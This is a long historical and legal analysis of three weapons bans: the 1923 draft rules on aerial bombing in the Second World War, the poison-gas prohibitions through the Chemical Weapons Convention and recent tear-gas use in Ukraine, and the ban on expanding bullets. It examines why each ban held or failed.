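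This account seems right about the trigger, but both air forces already had bombers within reach of the other's cities, and Britain had built its force around strategic bombing. From September 1939 to August 1940, Britain and Germany mostly held back from using a weapon they rated highly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a rule lasts only while the weapon seems useless. The contrast with Warsaw suggests that they held back more because the enemy could retaliate than because they respected the law.

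### Could the crews have kept the rule?

The best evidence that crews could not have complied, whatever their governments wanted, is the Butt Report of August 1941. David Bensusan-Butt, a British civil servant, compared 633 photographs that bombers had taken over their targets in June and July with what the crews said they had hit. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* calls the result a rude shock. Among aircraft that had supposedly attacked their target:

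| Conditions | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

A circle with a five-mile radius covers almost 79 square miles, so even the crews counted as successful could have been over the wrong town. They could not reliably follow an order to hit only a railway yard. This inability to comply explains much of why the limits gave way in 1940 and early 1941, when Britain was ordering attacks on military and industrial targets but its crews were scattering bombs over cities.

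The Butt report explains less of what came afterwards. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, added the next day that crews should aim at the built-up areas and not at dockyards or aircraft factories. This policy was older than the report, so it did not begin as a conclusion drawn from Butt that crews who could hit nothing smaller than a city might as well aim at one. On 9 July 1941, almost six weeks before the report began to circulate, Bottomley (1941), in *Letter, Norman Bottomley to Bomber Command*, confirmed that the main effort would go against civilian morale and the transport system, which he regarded as Germany's two weakest points.

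The dates do not settle the matter, because senior airmen already knew how badly their crews navigated at night. Their actions after accuracy improved are better evidence. In the spring of 1944 Bomber Command hit railway yards in France with a precision that would have been impossible three years earlier, but it continued to attack the centres of German cities until the last weeks of the war.

Britain could also have complied with the 1923 draft in 1941 by not bombing, as the draft required when a crew could not separate the target from the people around it. But after the fall of France, Britain had no army on the continent and no substitute for the bomber in attacking Germany at home. Because bombing was inaccurate, obeying the rule would have meant giving up much of that attack, and the government believed in bombing too strongly to do so. Obeying it would still have been a considerable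 military handicap when the Allies invaded Normandy in 1944. ESCLH Blog's *D-Day, Collateral Damage, and the 1923 Hague Draft Rules of Aerial Warfare* (2018) summarizes a paper in which Anthony Gaughan argues that the failure to adopt the 1923 limits on bombing in urban areas significantly affected the landings.

### What the bombing achieved

The British government had reason to doubt the theory of morale before acting on it. In June 1941, Chatfield rejected claims that morale was low in the heavily bombed ports of Portsmouth and Southampton, and reported that fewer people than expected were leaving them at night (*The special problem created by intensive night bombing at Portsmouth, Southampton*, 1941). According to War on the Rocks, nobody quite knew what damaging German morale meant or how it would help to win the war.

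After the war, the United States and Britain both investigated what the bombing had achieved. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that air raids had made Germans despondent and tired of the war, but that most of them kept working. German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944. The British Bombing Survey Unit concluded that the attempt to break morale by bombing towns had clearly failed, and thought these raids had reduced production only slightly. The Royal Air Force estimated that its bombers had destroyed at least 40 percent of each of more than twenty German cities.

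The American survey's staff judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe, largely because of the attacks on oil and transport in the last year of the war. Aviation fuel production at Germany's synthetic fuel plants fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. The British investigators gave most weight to the wrecking of the railways. The surveys' findings on morale support Scharre and Lamberth's view that bombing cities was largely ineffective, but that view does not apply to bombing in general.

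The pre-war air staffs had therefore been right that bombing could cripple a country, but it did so by hitting railways and fuel plants, not by terrorizing civilians. The jurists' 1923 list of lawful targets included railways carrying military traffic and arguably covered fuel plants too. Article 22 would have forbidden bombing to terrorize civilians. Britain and Germany would have lost much less military advantage from that ban than they supposed, but they learned this only after the cities had been bombed.

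### What survived into the rules of 1977

In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the 1907 balloon declaration "is not binding and will not be observed", according to the Lieber Institute. The Nuremberg trials produced no convictions for bombing cities.

Although the 1923 rules were never adopted, the League of Nations unanimously approved three similar principles in 1938: intentional bombing of civilians was illegal, crews must aim at identifiable military targets, and they must not hit nearby civilians through negligence. In 1963, a Tokyo court relied on the 1923 rules as evidence of customary law when it considered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

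States finally wrote a binding version in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 prohibits attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, much as Article 22 would have done. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives, which must offer a "definite military advantage", but it has no closed list of targets. Article 51 also bans the method used in 1942, so an attacker may not treat several clearly separate military targets in a town as one target and bomb the whole area.

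The protocol is looser than the jurists were about harm to civilians near a lawful target. The jurists had told crews away from the front not to bomb if the bombing would be indiscriminate. The protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, but it allows some civilian deaths, wherever the target is, as long as they are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States, whose delegation had asked for a similar rule in 1922, signed the protocol but has not ratified it.

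The protocol does not ban any kind of aircraft or bomb, so a government could accept it and keep its whole air force. It had also become easier to obey. American crews had used laser-guided bombs against bridges in Vietnam in 1972, and an air force with such bombs could destroy a target and spare the town around it.

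## Why did the ban on poison gas fail in 1915 and mostly hold later?

No army had a lethal gas shell ready when the First World War began in August 1914, but some had irritants. French soldiers carried a small number of tear-gas rifle grenades. That October, German guns fired about 3,000 shells at Neuve-Chapelle containing a powder that made people sneeze, and the French apparently did not notice. The 1899 declaration banned shells whose "sole object" was to spread gas, and these also scattered shrapnel, so Germany could call them lawful. In January 1915, German gunners tried about 18,000 tear-gas shells against the Russians at Bolimów in Poland, but the cold kept the liquid from evaporating.

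By then the western front had settled into trenches and Germany was short of shells. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed burying steel cylinders of chlorine in the front line and opening them when the wind blew towards the enemy. German factories already made chlorine in bulk, and cylinders could release far more of it at once than guns could fire. The declaration covered only projectiles, and German officials cited that wording, along with the French grenades, to argue that using cylinders broke no promise. They had a case under the declaration, but the Hague rules on land war also forbade poison, and Watts notes that the defenders described the early attacks as poisonous.

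Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army in the west, had a practical objection to gas. He warned that the enemy would copy the method and could use it far more often, because the wind there usually blows from the west.

### Ypres and after

On the afternoon of 22 April 1915, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders along about six kilometres of front north of Ypres and released some 150 tonnes of chlorine. The French and Algerian soldiers opposite had no masks. Those who were able to run fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. The Germans advanced about three kilometres, took some 50 guns and stopped at dusk. Their high command had treated the attack as a trial and sent no reserves to exploit it, so the Allies closed the gap and kept Ypres. Wartime reports put the dead at 5,000, but later estimates are mostly much lower.

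Germany broke the ban in 1915, before anyone knew the military value of gas. The German command had no proof that gas would work, but the war was at a stalemate and a chemist had promised that it would.

Britain replied that September by releasing chlorine from cylinders at Loos. In places the gas drifted back, and it injured about 2,600 British soldiers, seven of whom died. Early in 1916 French guns at Verdun began to fire shells of phosgene, a deadlier gas, with little more explosive than was needed to crack them open. The declaration prohibited exactly this weapon, and Germany was firing similar shells within months. Both sides had already abandoned the rule by April 1917, when the United States entered the war and the general participation clause released everyone from it.

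Watts reports that the political scientist Richard Price views the ban more favorably. In Price's reading, both sides refrained from using gas for a considerable part of the war, and the ban probably contributed to that. But the delay is weak evidence for this, because neither side had a lethal gas shell in 1914. The ban may have influenced the choice to use gas cylinders, though the shortage of shells was also a reason to use them.

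### What gas achieved

By the estimates that Watts cites, the armies fired as many as 66 million gas shells, spread more than 124,000 tons of chemicals and affected over a million soldiers. Augustin Prentiss, an American chemical officer, estimated the casualties in *Chemicals in War* (1937):

| Army | Gas casualties | Deaths from gas | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 419,000 | 56,000 | 13% |
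| Italy | 60,000 | 4,600 | 8% |
| Germany | 200,000 | 9,000 | 4–5% |
| British Empire | 189,000 | 8,100 | 4% |
| France | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| United States | 73,000 | 1,500 | 2% |

Historians doubt the Russian figures, which rest on poor records. If they are roughly right, gas killed about 91,000 soldiers in all, about 1% of the war's military deaths, and the armies used more than a ton of chemicals for each of those deaths.

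Masks explain much of why gas harmed some armies more than others. In the weeks after Ypres, Allied soldiers held wet cotton pads over their mouths. By the end of 1916, British troops had a respirator with a charcoal filter that stopped chlorine and phosgene, but Russian and Italian troops got good masks later. In October 1917, a German phosgene attack near Caporetto killed several hundred Italians in a ravine because their masks could not protect them against the dose. The attack contributed to one of the largest breakthroughs of the war.

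Against troops with good masks, gas was mainly useful for wounding and tiring them. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, is an oily liquid that blisters skin and can lie on the ground for days, so a mask alone did not protect against it. Gas caused more than a quarter of American battle casualties but killed few of them. Protective gear also makes soldiers less effective. Watts cites a later experiment in which soldiers made 17 to 23 percent more mental errors after seven hours in the heat in protective clothing. In the spring of 1918, German gunners exploited this effect by mixing gas with high explosive to slow the Allied gun crews before an assault.

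After the war, the armies thought gas was a useful addition to artillery but could not break a trench line by itself. Ludwig Haber, Fritz Haber's son, judged it a failure in *The Poisonous Cloud* (1986) because masks kept catching up. The American army valued gas enough to keep a permanent Chemical Warfare Service. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because how useful gas was depended heavily on the enemy's protection. That may also be why Watts and Crootof disagree about whether to call it an effective weapon.

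### A ban on first use

In 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which rarely criticizes armies in public, appealed to them to stop using gas. A treaty signed at Washington in 1922 would have banned it but never came into force. In 1925, at a Geneva conference on the arms trade, governments agreed on the Geneva Gas Protocol. It prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of similar liquids, materials and devices, as well as bacteriological warfare. Unlike the earlier ban, it covered gas released from cylinders, and Mahan's 1899 objection that nobody had yet tried the weapon no longer applied.

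The Protocol did not bar states from making or storing gas, and it had no inspectors. Under the French reservations, which Watts quotes as typical, France was bound only toward other parties, and only until they or their allies broke the ban. In effect, the parties promised one another not to use gas first, but each could still build up a large stock for retaliation. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. Japan ratified it in 1970.

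### Why gas stayed off the European battlefields

Neither Germany nor the Allies made significant use of gas in battle in Europe between 1939 and 1945, though Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. Watts still calls the armies' restraint unexplained, but the records contain some good clues.

In June 1940 Britain expected a German landing. Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard gas on the invaders while they were crowded on the beaches, whether or not Germany had used gas. One of his staff objected that Britain would throw away its moral advantage. Churchill, now prime minister, wrote on 30 June that he saw no need to wait for the enemy to use gas first, and Britain prepared to use it. Britain was a party to the Protocol but believed it might gain a great deal by breaking it. Germany did not invade, but if it had, Britain probably would have broken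 the Protocol.

Churchill considered gas again in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, and asked his staff for a cold-blooded study of drenching German cities with it. They advised against this because gas would not be decisive, would slow the Allied armies in France and would provoke German gas attacks on Britain. Churchill was unconvinced, but he complained that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The military objections were about expected gain and the enemy's reply, but his mention of the parsons is evidence that moral opinion also mattered, at least to Churchill.

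Germany had a stronger reason to consider using gas, because its chemists had discovered tabun, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes, and its factories had made about 12,000 tonnes of it. The Allies had nothing like it, but in 1943 Otto Ambros, one of the chemists in charge, told Hitler that they probably did. After the war, the armaments minister Albert Speer testified at Nuremberg that some Nazi leaders had wanted to use the new gas in 1944. He said that sensible army men thought the idea insane, because the Allies controlled the air and could destroy German cities with gas in return. Speer had good reason to present himself as an opponent of the idea, but he was right that the Allies controlled the air.

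Lack of preparation explains the absence of gas attacks in the first year or two of the Second World War better than in the last. Britain's stocks were small in 1940, but by 1944 both sides had plenty, and the Allies were shipping gas to the front in case they needed to retaliate. An American ship that German bombers sank in the port of Bari in December 1943 was carrying some 2,000 mustard gas bombs.

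Low expected gain also explains only part of why the ban mostly held. Gas was poorly suited to fast-moving armies because attackers would have had to cross the ground they had just poisoned, and the German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect. But it was well suited to defending a beach. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American landings in Normandy, later wrote that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have made his troops lose their foothold. If he was right, Germany gave up a large gain by not using its gas. That is evidence against the claim that a rule survives only while the weapon seems of little use, although Germany most likely held back out of fear.

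Scharre and Lamberth think fear of reprisal, not the world's disapproval, restrains armies in wartime. Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany could also bomb each other's cities and mutual fear did not stop them. He thinks governments treated gas as a special case because of the Hague ban. States had banned gas shells outright before anyone had one, while other rules restricted only how armies used a weapon. After the ban failed, politicians and campaigners could still call gas a breach of civilized conduct, and they did so throughout the 1920s. Many soldiers also disliked gas. Watts quotes a British veteran who found it "mean and treacherous" and thought it did more harm to the mind than to the body.

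Price argues that the taboo also affected the other causes. Officers who expected never to be allowed to use gas had little reason to train with it, and an army that had not trained with it would expect little from it. Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, puts more weight on the armies' own habits of fighting. Britain's 1940 plans to use gas are evidence against Price's view, since they suggest that the taboo was weak when a government thought its survival was at stake.

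The difference between gas and bombing also has a simpler explanation. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, "no gas" was a clear line, so an accident like the one over London in August 1940 was much less likely to set off reprisals. That line came from the law, and its clarity made the threat of retaliation more effective.

### The wars where armies did use gas

If fear of retaliation restrained Germany, armies should have been more willing to use gas on enemies who could not retaliate or protect themselves. The main cases between the First World War and the war in Ukraine fit this prediction well.

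| War | Who used gas | Had the user accepted a ban? | Did the other side have masks? | Could it reply in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy: mustard gas, mostly from aircraft | Yes, and so had Ethiopia | Almost none | No |
| China, 1937–45 | Japan: irritants and mustard gas | No, it had signed but not ratified | Few | Barely |
| Iran–Iraq, 1983–88 | Iraq: mustard gas and nerve agents | Yes, and so had Iran | Some, but too few | Not on any scale |
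| Syria, 2013–18 | The government: sarin and chlorine | Yes | Almost none | Not the rebels it attacked |

Two of these governments also fought better-armed enemies. Japan used gas repeatedly in China but hardly ever against American forces, and President Roosevelt had threatened to retaliate with gas. Iraq used it for years against Iran but did not use it in 1991 against an American-led coalition whose troops had masks and whose governments could retaliate far more forcefully. The law was the same for each government against both enemies, so it cannot explain the difference.

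The Iraqi case also shows an army learning that gas was useful. Iraq first used it to stop massed Iranian infantry. By April 1988 it was firing nerve agents as part of planned offensives, including the one that retook the Faw peninsula in about two days. Iraq also had superior artillery and armour, so gas was only one cause of that victory. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft had gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people, mostly civilians. Other governments responded weakly, and Iraq faced few consequences for breaking the Protocol.

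Price's taboo does explain some of the offenders' behavior. Italy and Iraq concealed or denied their use of gas for as long as they could, which suggests they expected it to have bad consequences for them. Italy later also defended its use of gas as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Europeans had long placed peoples such as the Ethiopians outside the circle of "civilized" states, and Price argues that this weakened the taboo against using gas on them.

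States have not always used gas against enemies who could not retaliate. Watts cites a count of only six wars in which chemical weapons were used, out of the hundreds fought in the twentieth century. That count overstates the restraint, because most of the armies in those wars had no gas. The United States in 1945 is a better test. It had large stocks, had not ratified the Protocol and was fighting an enemy with little ability to retaliate against it. American planners had studied using gas in the attack on Iwo Jima, where nearly 7,000 Americans died, and in May 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested trying it on Japanese troops who would not leave their positions. Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and no president changed that policy before the war ended. This is better evidence for Price's argument than anything from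 Europe, though it is imperfect because flamethrowers served some of the same purposes and Japan could have retaliated against the Chinese.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 replaced the promise not to use gas first with a ban on having it. Its parties may not develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so an enemy's breach no longer frees them to retaliate with such weapons. They cannot attach reservations to its articles. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to declared military sites and to ordinary chemical plants. A party can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, though none has done so.

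The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. They declared some 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are not parties. When the United States and Russia signed the Convention in 1993, they had nuclear weapons, large conventional forces and ageing gas stocks that were expensive to keep safe, so they gave up less by joining than Iraq would have. Their disarmament is therefore weak evidence that states will give up a weapon they value.

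Under the current definition, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends to use its toxicity to harm people. The container doesn't matter, so the German argument of 1915 would now fail.

Inspection did not end chemical attacks in Syria. In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Government forces then turned to chlorine, which inspectors could not eliminate because cities need it to purify water. According to the *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026), from Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, the OPCW's investigators found that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians. The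 investigators also blamed the air force for the chlorine that killed 43 people at Douma in April 2018. The next day the rebels there agreed to leave, although they had already been under siege for years.

The disarmament also missed some sarin, which killed dozens more people at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. But losing the declared stock left the government relying mainly on a much less lethal substitute.

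### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Convention also forbids riot control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare", although police may use them. One reason is that soldiers under attack cannot tell which gas they face and may assume it is lethal. Another is that tear gas has military uses. The United States used thousands of tonnes of CS, a type of tear gas, in Vietnam, partly to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers, and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it.

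A trench or dugout stops bullets and most shell fragments, but gas gets in and builds up in the enclosed space. CS burns the eyes and airways within seconds, so soldiers must put on masks at once or come out, where they are exposed to drones, artillery and rifles. Russian troops can therefore benefit from using the gas even if it kills no one itself. Small drones have made the method cheaper and more precise, because a pilot can drop one grenade at the entrance to one dugout without waiting for the wind.

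The official evidence of gas use in Ukraine has become much stronger since May 2024, when the OPCW called both sides' accusations "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*. OPCW experts have since examined samples from several attacks. One took place on 28 February 2025 near the village of Mariivka, where Ukrainian border guards said they shot at a drone approaching their dugout and found two gas grenades where it crashed. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) states that two laboratories independently detected the tear gas CS in the grenades and in the soil and plants around them, with traces on the drone's frame. The experts were not asked to trace where the grenades came from, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

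Dutch and German intelligence did blame Russia. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) says that Russian use of tear gas had become standard practice, with the military leadership's support. It says Russia was also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that can kill in a closed space. The Convention bans all use of chloropicrin in war. The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) repeats the charge about both agents. None of the OPCW's published laboratory results described here concerns chloropicrin, so the accusation about it depends more on trust in the intelligence services.

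In November 2026 Ukraine published its investigation of an attack on 20 September 2024, in which a small drone dropped a CS tear-gas grenade on a border guards' post near the village of Illinka. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first to link CS to the Russian military. The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, but it has not attributed the attacks itself (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks*, 2026). Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. Its envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026).

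Ukraine's count of Russian chemical attacks since 2022 rose from more than 9,000 in July 2025 to about 14,000 in November 2026. Nobody has independently checked most of these cases. Soldiers needed medical care in about 3,000 cases. By July 2025, Ukraine had attributed at least three deaths directly to the chemicals, but the Dutch ministry believed that conventional weapons had killed far more soldiers after gas drove them from cover.

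Ukraine's delegation told the OPCW in March 2026 that Russian gas attacks were not widespread in 2022. They increased after Russia failed to win quickly, and a new gas grenade that reached Russian troops at the end of 2023 made them easier. As in 1915, a stalemate in the trenches seems to have made gas look more useful.

Ukrainian soldiers are better equipped than the victims in Ethiopia or Syria were. Many have masks, and Ukraine could obtain tear gas if it wanted to retaliate. But masks help only if soldiers put them on in time. Using CS tear gas on Russian trenches would be a mild punishment compared with the threat of nerve agents in 1944, and it would embarrass the governments that support Ukraine. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked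 the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia remains a party to the Convention and has not claimed a right to use tear gas in war.

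## Did expanding bullets stay banned because armies had other bullets?

The ban on expanding bullets is only partly an example of a rule written before a weapon's military value was known. In 1899 nobody had much experience of bombing or gas shells, but the British army had already used expanding bullets in India and the Sudan and wanted to keep them. Most of the governments that outvoted Britain had no such bullets and doubted that anyone needed them. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) argues that both horror at the wounds and self-interest shaped the vote. The ban let governments show some progress on arms limits while giving up little, and it took away a weapon that people associated with British power.

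Britain later accepted the ban and gave up the bullet, probably in part because armies had other bullets that did nearly the same job. But Britain may also have feared for its reputation, and the ban may forbid something few armies want.

### The explosive bullet of 1868

The 1899 ban built on an earlier one. In the 1860s Russia developed an explosive rifle bullet to blow up ammunition wagons. A British officer, Major Fosbery, designed another explosive bullet that helped troops judge distances in steep mountains. In 1867 the Russians altered their bullet to explode in soft targets too, such as a man or a horse, and the Tsar then called for a ban.

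Prussia wanted the 1868 St Petersburg talks to cover new weapons in general. According to *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026), a study for the European army commanders' organisation Finabel, Britain objected that it was unwise to regulate weapons nobody could yet foresee, and the Swedish delegation said that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". The sixteen states at the talks settled for banning explosive or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

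The weight limit roughly separated rifle bullets from artillery shells. A shell can hit many soldiers at once, but a rifle bullet normally hits one, and an ordinary bullet is enough to disable him. An exploding bullet would also "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", in the words of the declaration. The delegates in effect argued that armies already had a good substitute for exploding bullets.

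That argument did not hold for aircraft and vehicles, which can often keep going with a few small holes in them. Airmen took up explosive bullets in the First World War, and armies later used explosive rounds against light armour. Since the Vietnam War they have also fired grenades at troops from launchers, although these weigh less than 400 grams. Few governments protested. In Trobec's account, the remaining ban is roughly on bullets designed to explode inside a single person. The British military manual allows explosive rounds of 0.5 inch or 20 mm against equipment, even if they happen to wound people. It keeps the ban on explosive rounds designed solely for use against people, because a solid round will disable a soldier.

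The text of 1868 is still in force, but armies stopped following it where an ordinary bullet could not do the job.

### How a bullet wounds

For most of the nineteenth century, armies fired soft lead bullets, which tend to flatten when they hit someone. Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, dates the shock at modern gunshot wounds to the 1850s, when the new Minié bullet came into use. At a conference in Brussels in 1874, Sweden proposed extending the St Petersburg ban to soft lead bullets. Trobec explains that the proposal failed because changing to harder bullets would have cost armies too much.

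Twenty-five years later a similar ban passed easily. By then, armies had adopted smokeless powder, which drove bullets so fast that the lead needed a hard metal jacket. They had therefore already paid for bullets that kept their shape, for reasons unrelated to the law. Public opinion had also changed. In *Bullets That Do Not Kill*, Abbenhuis (2026) describes a press outcry in the 1890s, with graphic pictures of dum-dum wounds, that helped to justify the ban. But the outcry could succeed so easily only because most armies had already changed their bullets.

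The new bullets disappointed British troops because they often passed straight through the men they hit. Only the energy a bullet loses inside the body can do damage there, and a bullet's energy is proportional to the square of its speed. A bullet that enters at 600 metres per second and leaves at 550 keeps (550/600)², or 84 percent, of its energy, so it loses only 16 percent in the body.

An expanding bullet loses its energy much faster. If the jacket leaves the lead exposed at the tip, the lead flattens on impact and the jacket peels back. If the tip is hollow, tissue enters the cavity and forces its walls outwards. A bullet that doubles in diameter pushes against four times as much tissue and may stop inside the body, leaving all its energy there.

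Chas quotes British surgeons on the wounds. Cuthbert Wallace wrote in 1901 that an ordinary small bullet made a round hole slightly smaller than itself, while wounds from expanding bullets always involved broken bone and a large, irregular cavity. Sir Alexander Ogston objected that a bullet's speed and weight caused most of the damage, and that it was out of place to call any modern bullet humane.

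The next generation of bullets supported Ogston's argument. France adopted a pointed bullet in 1899, Germany in 1905, Russia in 1908 and Britain in 1911. Armies wanted them for their range and accuracy. Parks (2010), in *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition*, reports that the new German bullet weighed a third less than the old one but left the rifle at 2,880 feet per second instead of 2,093. It therefore carried about 29 percent more energy, and its range rose from 2,700 yards to 3,800.

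A pointed bullet is heavier at the back, so it tends to fly tail first, and only its spin keeps the point forward. Inside a body, the spin no longer steadies the bullet, and it often turns over. While sideways, it tears a much wider channel, and at short range the strain may also break it apart. According to 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015), these wounds were arguably worse than those from dum-dums. Soldiers and doctors in 1914 often blamed such wounds on illegal bullets.

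These bullets still complied with the declaration, because a fully jacketed bullet that turns over does not "expand or flatten easily". Captain Crozier had warned in 1899 that designers could get round the ban in just this way, though they seem to have done it by accident.

| Bullet | What it tends to do in the body | Position under the 1899 ban |
|---|---|---|
| Soft lead without a jacket | Flattens and makes a wide wound | Armies that still used old rifles in 1914 treated it as lawful |
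| Round-nosed with a full jacket | Passes straight through | Lawful |
| Dum-dum or hollow-nosed rifle bullet | Opens out and may stay in the body | Banned |
| Pointed with a full jacket | Turns over, and may break up at short range | Lawful |
| Hollow-point pistol bullet | Opens out, with much less energy than a rifle bullet | Disputed in war; police may use it |

Governments have since refused to extend the ban to bullets that turn over or break up. Sweden proposed new limits on small-calibre ammunition at the conference of 1978 to 1980 that produced the CCW, and Switzerland tried again in 1995 and 2001. Parks, who negotiated for the United States, says most governments didn't think the wounds were serious enough to need a new rule. He also suspects Sweden was trying to delay a NATO decision on rifle ammunition while Sweden finished its own rifle. Sweden's proposal faced the same obstacle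 as in 1874 because it would have restricted bullets that nearly every army was using.

### Why Britain gave up the dum-dum

Britain went to war with the Boer republics in South Africa in October 1899, less than three months after the conference. It had not signed the declaration, and the Boers were not parties either, so it was free to use expanding bullets, but it went back to the ordinary jacketed bullet. British newspapers had defended the dum-dum before the war, but Chas finds that almost none did during it, and the *Daily Mail* praised the government for the change. One local paper reported that Boers hit by the ordinary bullet did not notice until long afterwards, the same complaint that had led to the dum-dum.

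The restraint may not have been complete. *Over a century of service*, a medical history of the British .303 bullet, treats the use of expanding bullets by either side in that war as conjecture. There was also a possible motive besides reputation. In a hot, dirty barrel, the lead in one of the hollow-nosed British bullets could tear loose and leave the jacket behind.

Britain's conduct in India is better evidence that reputation mattered. In a written answer in Hansard (1904), the Secretary of State for India said that general manufacture of dum-dum ammunition there had stopped in 1902 and that troops could use the remaining stock only for practice. In 1910, a member of Parliament said that British soldiers were forbidden to use expanding bullets even on the North-West Frontier, and the minister who replied did not correct him (Hansard, 1910). Britain had given up the bullet where it had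 said it needed it most, even though the law still allowed its use there because the frontier tribes were not parties to the declaration.

When Britain accepted the ban in 1907, it was therefore confirming a decision it had largely made already. The new Liberal government wanted to cut military spending and to be seen as a supporter of arms control. Its military delegates advised accepting the ban only if every state did, because they feared meeting an enemy with bullets of "high stopping efficiency" when Britain had none. British officers evidently still thought such bullets could be useful. The government joined even though the United States stayed out.

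The charge of using dum-dums could be damaging. When Germany complained officially in 1914 about a flat-nosed British revolver bullet, Britain hurriedly withdrew it from the front. Other unjacketed revolver bullets that were also likely to expand stayed in service, so the withdrawal protected Britain's reputation more than it protected German soldiers. The armies kept their jacketed rifle bullets even after the United States entered the war and its entry released them from the declaration.

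### Why police use them and soldiers mostly do not

Many police forces use hollow-point pistol bullets. An officer usually fires at short range, with other people nearby, and needs to stop an armed person immediately. According to a 1997 brief from the US Office of Justice Programs, hollow-points penetrate less deeply than jacketed bullets and pass through what they hit less often. They are therefore less likely to injure someone behind the target.

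Soldiers, by contrast, often need bullets that penetrate. Their enemies may be far away, behind a wall or wearing body armour, and a bullet that expands on the first thing it hits may never reach them. The Dutch made the same point about jungle stockades in 1899. Expanding bullets have also tended to jam automatic weapons, and the British army did not allow one of its own expanding bullets in machine guns. Parks thinks armies kept jacketed bullets more because they fed reliably than because of the law, since most states never joined the declaration. He says some military weapons have worked reliably with expanding bullets, but only since about 1970.

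Parks was a Pentagon lawyer speaking for himself, and he wanted to show that the ban had little influence. He also wrongly says the 1899 conference took place during the Boer War. But his technical argument is plausible, and it explains why even governments outside the treaty did not quickly adopt the bullet. It explains Britain less well, because Britain had expanding rifle bullets in service and withdrew them.

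The different rules for police and soldiers make some sense, because a pistol bullet carries much less energy than a rifle bullet. Even when it expands, it usually does less damage than the rifle bullets banned in 1899. The hard cases are military operations that resemble police work, such as freeing hostages or fighting a suicide bomber in a crowd.

### The present legal dispute

Only about thirty states have joined the declaration, so the ban can bind the others only through customary law. *Expanding Bullets*, part of a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross, concludes that the ban binds every state, in civil wars as well as wars between states. It relies on military manuals, criminal laws and official statements, many of them from states that never joined the declaration. It finds no state that claimed a right to use these bullets in war, with the possible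 exception of the United States.

The Pentagon's law-of-war manual now treats expanding bullets as unlawful only if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury. It cites a 2013 review, carried out with the State Department, that concluded the 1899 ban was not customary law. The manual describes this as the long-standing American view, and Crozier's objections in 1899 support that. But the ICRC points out that several earlier American manuals prohibited expanding bullets. Chas contrasts the American manual with those of Britain, Canada and Australia, which all condemn the use of such bullets.

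The United States has also acted on its view. An army legal review of a pistol for special operations forces, cited by the ICRC, allowed expanding ammunition if there was "a clear showing of military necessity". In 2017 the US Army chose a new pistol, the M17, and bought both jacketed and hollow-point cartridges for it. The hollow-point is for situations where a bullet that passed through its target might hit someone else.

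The two sides disagree partly about why armies avoid expanding bullets. The Pentagon manual gives technical reasons, such as the risk of a malfunction. If those were the only reasons, the armies' restraint would not count towards customary law. But a technical preference doesn't explain why states outside the treaty have made using the bullets a crime, so the ICRC seems to have the better argument about ordinary combat. Its case is weaker for police-like operations. The British international lawyer Christopher Greenwood argued in 2001 that the declaration was not customary law, and that suffering inflicted on a fighter to protect civilians is not "unnecessary".

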